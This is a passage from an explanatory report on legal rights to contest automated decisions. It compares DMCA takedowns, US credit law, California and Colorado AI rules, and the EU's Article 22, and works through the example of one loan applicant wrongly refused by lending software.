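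The critic can reply with a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must include the critic's name, address and telephone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform forwards it to the studio. To keep its protection against a claim by the critic, the platform must restore the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice. If the studio tells the platform within that time that it has sued to stop the infringement, the video stays down.

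US law permits some unauthorised copying as fair use, including for criticism, but no one, not even the platform, has to decide during this process whether the critic's use of the clip qualifies. The scheme is closest to a procedural contestation rule because it sets out detailed steps but produces no ruling on the merits unless someone sues. Even after a successful counter-notice, the video stays offline for about two weeks, which is long enough to matter for a campaign advertisement just before an election.

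Loren (2011) warns that such quick removal invites abuse by copyright owners who want to silence critics or claim more protection than the law gives them. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) found evidence of a broader problem in a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated and sent to Google's search service. They judged nearly 30% of the sampled requests to be of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the material did not match the work that the sender said it infringed. Some of the questionable requests may have been valid, and a search engine is not typical of every website, but the study gives good reason to think that many removals deserved a challenge.

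The same study describes counter-notices as inadequate and rarely used, and service providers told the researchers that they seldom received them. The critic in the example would have to hand over personal details and risk a federal lawsuit to get a short video back. Copyright owners, by contrast, often employ specialist firms that detect material and send notices automatically, so one more notice costs them very little.

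The Act penalises people who knowingly make false statements in a notice or counter-notice. Goldman's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* discusses a case in which a court allowed a claim over allegedly false counter-notices to go ahead even though YouTube had never restored the videos. The threat that it might restore them was enough to support damages. The prospect of such a claim is likely to deter an individual user more than a film studio with lawyers on its staff.

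The US procedures for billing disputes and copyright takedowns both give interim relief to whoever complains first. In a billing dispute, that is the individual who objects to a company's charge. In a copyright dispute, it is usually the company, and the individual has to contest a removal that has already happened. A person facing an automated decision is normally in the same position as the individual whose material was removed, so copying the takedown procedure's deadlines would do little for that person unless the rules also changed who bears the delay.

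### Credit reports and refused loans

Two other federal laws apply more directly to the refused loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that using a "black-box model" does not excuse a lender from this duty, as LexBlog reports. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relies on a credit report must tell the applicant which credit bureau supplied it. The applicant can then dispute errors in the report, and the bureau and the company that supplied the data must investigate and respond within 30 days, according to Auto Remarketing's *AFSA explains 4 top problems associated with credit reporting to House lawmakers*. But neither law requires the lender to reconsider the refusal. An applicant who gets a namesake's debt removed from the file has to apply again,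 and an applicant whose data were correct cannot use the dispute process to challenge an unreasonable score. Kaminski and Urban mention neither law in their abstract or introduction, and chose neither as a case study.

The correction procedure handles a huge number of disputes, and consumers are unhappy with it. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, told Congress that the CFPB received 5 million complaints about the three main credit bureaus in 2025. A complaint does not prove an error, and the figure does not show how many complaints led to a correction. The Center was opposing several bills, one of which would abolish punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and cap other damages. If that bill passed, bureaus would risk paying less in damages for poor investigations.

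### New rules in California and Colorado

California has since gone further than federal law. In 2025 its privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, which they define as technology that processes personal information to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment, pay and healthcare. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s ADMT Regulations* (2026).

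The rules give a person the right to opt out of a business's use of the technology for a significant decision about them. A business does not have to offer this opt-out if it lets the person appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The state's privacy statute required the agency to write rules on access and opt-out rights, which may explain why the appeal is an exception rather than a separate right.

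The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. One landlord may let applicants avoid the software but give them no appeal if a human then rejects them, while another may screen everyone by software and offer an appeal afterwards. An appeal is probably more useful to someone who learns about a mistake only from the result. A person may get neither option for some decisions, because the rules also exempt certain uses in work and education, such as allocating tasks or setting pay, if the technology does not unlawfully discriminate.

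Before using the technology, a business must explain its purpose, how it processes personal information and how its output affects the decision. A person can later ask what role the output played in their case. The business must acknowledge the request within 10 business days and answer within 45 days, which it can extend by another 45. The person could use the answer as evidence in an appeal, but might have to wait 90 days for it.

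The rules apply only to for-profit businesses that meet a size threshold, such as annual revenue of more than about $25 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. California's privacy statute also exempts much of the personal information covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws. A bank's refusal of a personal loan may therefore fall largely outside the rules, even though the rules list lending among the significant decisions. Individuals cannot sue over a breach and depend on the agency or the state's attorney general to act.

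Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, included a more direct right to appeal. It covered decisions in which a high-risk AI system was a substantial factor, a broader test than Article 22's "solely". After an adverse decision, the company using the system had to give the person its main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an opportunity to appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, unless the delay would be against the person's interests, for example by endangering their life.

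An applicant whose file wrongly listed a namesake's debt could thus have corrected the data and had the same company reconsider its refusal, which the federal credit laws do not guarantee. However, the 2024 text set no deadline for deciding the appeal, and only the attorney general could enforce the law. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite. Anyone hoping to use the appeal would need to check for later amendments, because legislators were still divided over the law's content.

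## The gaps the authors find and the dispute over how to fill them

### The gaps

In the US, nobody has a general right to challenge an automated decision by a private company. Kaminski and Urban saw little sign in 2021 that lawmakers meant to create one, since US proposals focused on systemic regulation. Their proposal would fill this gap by covering companies as well as government. Kaminski made a similar case in March 2022 when she testified at a California Privacy Protection Agency hearing, which Urban chaired. She said that other countries were moving towards a right to contest while US proposals still largely left out individual rights, and that California had a chance to lead.

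The EU has a right to contest AI decisions, but Kaminski and Urban found that regulators had given no meaningful guidance on what it involves or how to apply it. Kaminski told the hearing that when neither the European Data Protection Board nor a court has interpreted one of the GDPR's many broad terms, the company applying the law works out its meaning. European companies do this knowing that a human rights court may later disagree and that regulators can impose huge fines. A US state that copied the wording of Article 22 would give companies the same discretion with fewer of these checks, so it would have more reason to write a contestation rule. Kaminski and Urban offer their four archetypes as a basis for choosing one.

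The remaining gap is in what people know before they challenge a decision. Kaminski and Urban warn that people will not be able to challenge decisions meaningfully if companies handle notice and transparency badly. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* draws four requirements from their article: meaningful notice, an explanation of the decision, an opportunity for human review, and a process for correcting wrong results. These requirements depend on each other. For example, if a bank explains a refusal clearly but its reviewers cannot change it, the applicant gains little.

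In her testimony, Kaminski called the scholarly debate over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation "rather silly". She said an explanation must include whatever the person needs to challenge the decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* almost three years later.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is more specific about who should review decisions. It proposes that a private firm run an appeal unit with some structural independence, and that people could then take their case to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. It also calls for public reporting of aggregated results, which would make it easier to notice when many separate complaints have the same cause.

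### One refused loan in three places

Suppose lending software refuses an applicant a loan in early 2027. The applicant's file lists a debt owed by someone else with the same name. The software also lowers the score of anyone who has moved three times in five years, which the applicant considers unfair. The applicant therefore has one complaint about the data and another about the model.

In an EU country, the bank must tell the applicant that software makes the decision and explain in general terms how it works. After the refusal, the applicant can ask how the software reached this result, and the bank normally has a month to respond. If the score came from a credit agency and the bank relies heavily on it, the applicant can ask the agency too. A good answer would mention both the debt and the penalty for moving. The applicant can then contest the refusal with the bank and ask for human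 intervention.

The bank would struggle to defend a refusal based on someone else's debt. It might defend the penalty for moving by saying that frequent movers default more often. Article 22 lists no grounds on which a challenge to that penalty must succeed. The applicant could go to a regulator or a court. Article 22 would not help if a loan officer had really made the decision.

In California, the applicant first has to find out whether the state's rules on automated decisions cover the lender. An exemption for data under federal financial privacy law may exclude it, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warns that many automated systems may fall outside the rules. If the rules do apply, the applicant can ask what role the software's output played in the refusal, but may wait 90 days for an answer. If the lender has chosen to offer an appeal, a human reviewer can overturn the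 refusal. If it chose to offer an opt-out instead, the applicant could avoid the software only by opting out before the decision, and there may be no appeal afterwards.

An applicant in a state without such rules, or a Californian whose lender is exempt, has to rely on federal credit law. The applicant learns the specific reasons for the refusal and can dispute the debt with the credit bureau, but the refusal stands even if the bureau removes the debt. Nobody has to consider the complaint about the penalty for moving unless the penalty amounts to unlawful discrimination, and Stewart points out that people claiming discrimination must usually sue before they can obtain the evidence for it.

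Colorado will also have new rules from 1 January 2027. Its legislature replaced the 2024 AI law before it took effect, so nobody used the appeal it provided. Zweifel-Keegan describes the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, as narrower.

### Access to evidence

In all three places, the applicant would struggle to support the complaint about the model, because nobody has to let them test the software. Stewart's study of 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 gives some idea of how much this matters. The cases come from 19 countries and cover seven areas, including credit, employment, housing and welfare benefits. Stewart counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment for the challenger, an injunction, a regulator's finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000.

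Of the 168 cases, 120 had ended. Challengers with full or partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Explanations seemed to make little difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those who had received a detailed explanation and for those who had received none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost. The paper's tables give slightly different numbers of unsuccessful cases, but the differences are too small to change the overall pattern.

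These figures do not show that more people would win if they had more evidence. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, defendants often settle when damaging documents come out, and judges may grant access more readily when a case looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and calls the findings diagnostic rather than causal.

The study's method probably widens the difference further. Stewart looked for cases partly among regulators' published settlements and findings, most of which count as successes by definition. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challenger could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects how good the case was. A single researcher did all the coding, although recoding 50 cases two weeks later gave the same answer on access in 47.

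Evidence is also of little use if the law protects the defendant. All six cases against online platforms failed, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, a US statute that shields platforms from much of the liability for what their users post. Six cases are too few to prove much, and the coding is open to question. The Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), without ruling on Section 230. The plaintiffs in that case had not yet reached the stage of obtaining evidence from the company, but Stewart records full access. Still, the basic point is sound, and it supports attaching legal grounds to a right to contest, because a person can understand exactly what a system did and still lose if no law forbids it.

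Stewart proposes letting people test the software themselves without filing a lawsuit. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version and could submit up to 50 altered sets of inputs. The loan applicant could remove the house moves and see whether the score rose above the approval threshold. If the score changed enough, the applicant would have grounds for an appeal and the lender would have to justify the change. The applicant would not see the inside of the model. A dishonest lender might make the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

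### Audits or appeals

A supporter of systemic regulation might say that an auditor should deal with the penalty for moving. An auditor can compare the results of thousands of applicants who moved often with those of thousands who did not, whereas each applicant sees only their own. Andrew Selbst, a law professor who spoke at the same 2022 hearing as Kaminski, argued that impact assessments and audits can be much more useful than explanations after the event, because they focus on what businesses do when they design and test a system. They can also protect people who would never complain.

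Kaminski agreed with Selbst on many points but saw serious problems with relying on impact assessments alone. Regulators developed this approach for physical dangers such as car crashes, where they can count the injuries. Automated decisions often harm people's rights, and people disagree about what counts as discrimination or unfairness. A company that assesses its own software therefore gets to define fairness. Under the GDPR, it has to consult the people affected only where appropriate, a simple survey may be enough, and it does not have to publish the assessment. Kaminski wanted affected people to have a say in these assessments. She also thought companies should use what they learn from an assessment in the information they give individuals.

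Even a good audit does not settle an individual case. In Stewart's example, an audit finds a "3% disparate impact", meaning that a system's results differ by that much between groups, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from this whether their own refusal was wrong. An appeal, however, is a poor way to deal with the penalty for moving, since the applicant might win an exception while the lender kept applying the penalty to everyone else. Appeals seem better suited to correcting wrong facts about a person, and audits to addressing bad rules that affect many people. This is a good reason to have both, as Kaminski and Urban propose.

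### A human reviewer or a better machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that people would be better off with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" than with a right to a human one. The argument covers only government decisions that give people benefits or coerce them, such as those on welfare and bail.

Huq's argument starts with accuracy. Due process does not guarantee everyone a correct result, only a system that keeps the overall error rate acceptably low. Where humans and software can do the same task, Huq expects the software to make fewer mistakes in many cases. One study Huq cites, of domestic violence defendants whom judges had released before trial, estimated that relying on machine predictions could cut the rate of repeat offending from 20% to 10%. Critics question whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person.

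Huq also doubts that people get more respect from a human. A welfare claimant may have to reveal personal failings to a hurried official who dislikes them, and an impersonal system could spare them that. Human reasoning can be as opaque as a model's. Huq suggests frequent audits as one alternative for dealing with automation bias, because individuals may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard".

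For Huq, a well-calibrated system must at a minimum not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual industry performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the detail for later work. Huq would not use machines where there is too little data or where the decision calls for moral judgment.

Kaminski shares some of these doubts about human involvement. She told the California agency that placing a human in the loop is "the least sophisticated and probably the most problematic" way to govern automated decisions. These humans rarely have real power, and it is hard to train them and keep them alert enough to take over from a machine when necessary. She reads Article 22 as requiring more than a human in the loop, and prefers strong individual rights combined with systemic oversight.

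*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates her concern. Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a software risk score when sentencing, as long as it was not the determining factor. A human judge sentenced Eric Loomis, but as Stewart notes, Loomis could not find out how the software had weighted the information about him.

Huq's argument works much better against a right to a human decision than against a right to contest. Suppose, with invented figures, that loan officers would wrongly refuse 500 out of 10,000 applicants and software would wrongly refuse 200. On accuracy alone, the lender should use the software. But 200 people would still be wrongly refused, and good calibration would not give them a way to object. In one case Huq recounts, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the mistake came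 to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq's doubts matter for the design of a review. If reviewers can replace an accurate score with their own impression of the applicant, they may add more mistakes than they remove. The risk is lower if they concentrate on new evidence, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else, and then have the software assess the corrected file. In some cases, software might handle the challenge itself. *Conceptualising Contestability*, which analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, found that only a couple considered contesting a decision within the AI system or through another one.

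### Who can use the right

A right to contest mainly helps people who use it, and some lack the ability or resources to do so. Huq thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct an imbalance of power by asserting their rights. The record of online privacy rights is also discouraging, since people often give up their data for small immediate rewards.

Wealthier people may not need the right as often. *Analog Privilege* (Levesque, 2024) describes how they can bypass AI and deal with a person instead, for example when they apply for a mortgage. Some US systems flag poor families for possible child mistreatment when they seek mental health care through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Families who pay a private therapist for the same conditions do not show up in these systems. If this pattern is common, people with little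 time and money will face more automated decisions and have to bring more of the challenges. But without a right to contest, they would face the same decisions with even less chance of changing them, so this is mainly an argument for making the right easier to use.

To learn what would help people contest algorithmic decisions, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people in Europe and North America who had rented out their homes for short stays. A third of them knew little about AI. Each participant read an invented letter in which their city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental. The letter warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The researchers based the scenario on software that Amsterdam had planned but, as of January 2024,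 had not used.

Participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the decision, rather than only read an explanation. They also asked for support from the city and others in the same position, and wanted to know who was responsible for each part of the process. The study could not show whether such help would make more challenges succeed, because the case was imaginary. The participants all had a home to rent out, and nine had a background in law or computer science. People who depend on welfare payments would probably need more help than these participants did.

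Stewart's figures also suggest that resources matter. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had access to evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. Challengers with private lawyers but no access to evidence succeeded in one case out of eight. These agencies and groups can choose strong cases, so money does not explain the whole difference, but few loan applicants could hope for similar help with an individual complaint.

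Collective action could spread the cost. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a later paper by Kaminski and Malgieri, describes how recent US and EU laws have begun to give affected groups a part in governing AI. It calls for treating these groups as rights holders and for recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, along with other ways for people to use their individual rights together. A tenants' association, for example, might challenge the penalty for moving on behalf of renters and pay one expert to examine the software. The only challenge in Stewart's sample that succeeded without evidence also depended on collective pressure. In 2021, California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits system after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

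Group rights would raise new questions, such as who may speak for a group and whether the outcome binds members who disagree. They would also do little to help an applicant whose file wrongly includes the debt of someone with the same name, since the applicant may be the only person able to notice the mistake.
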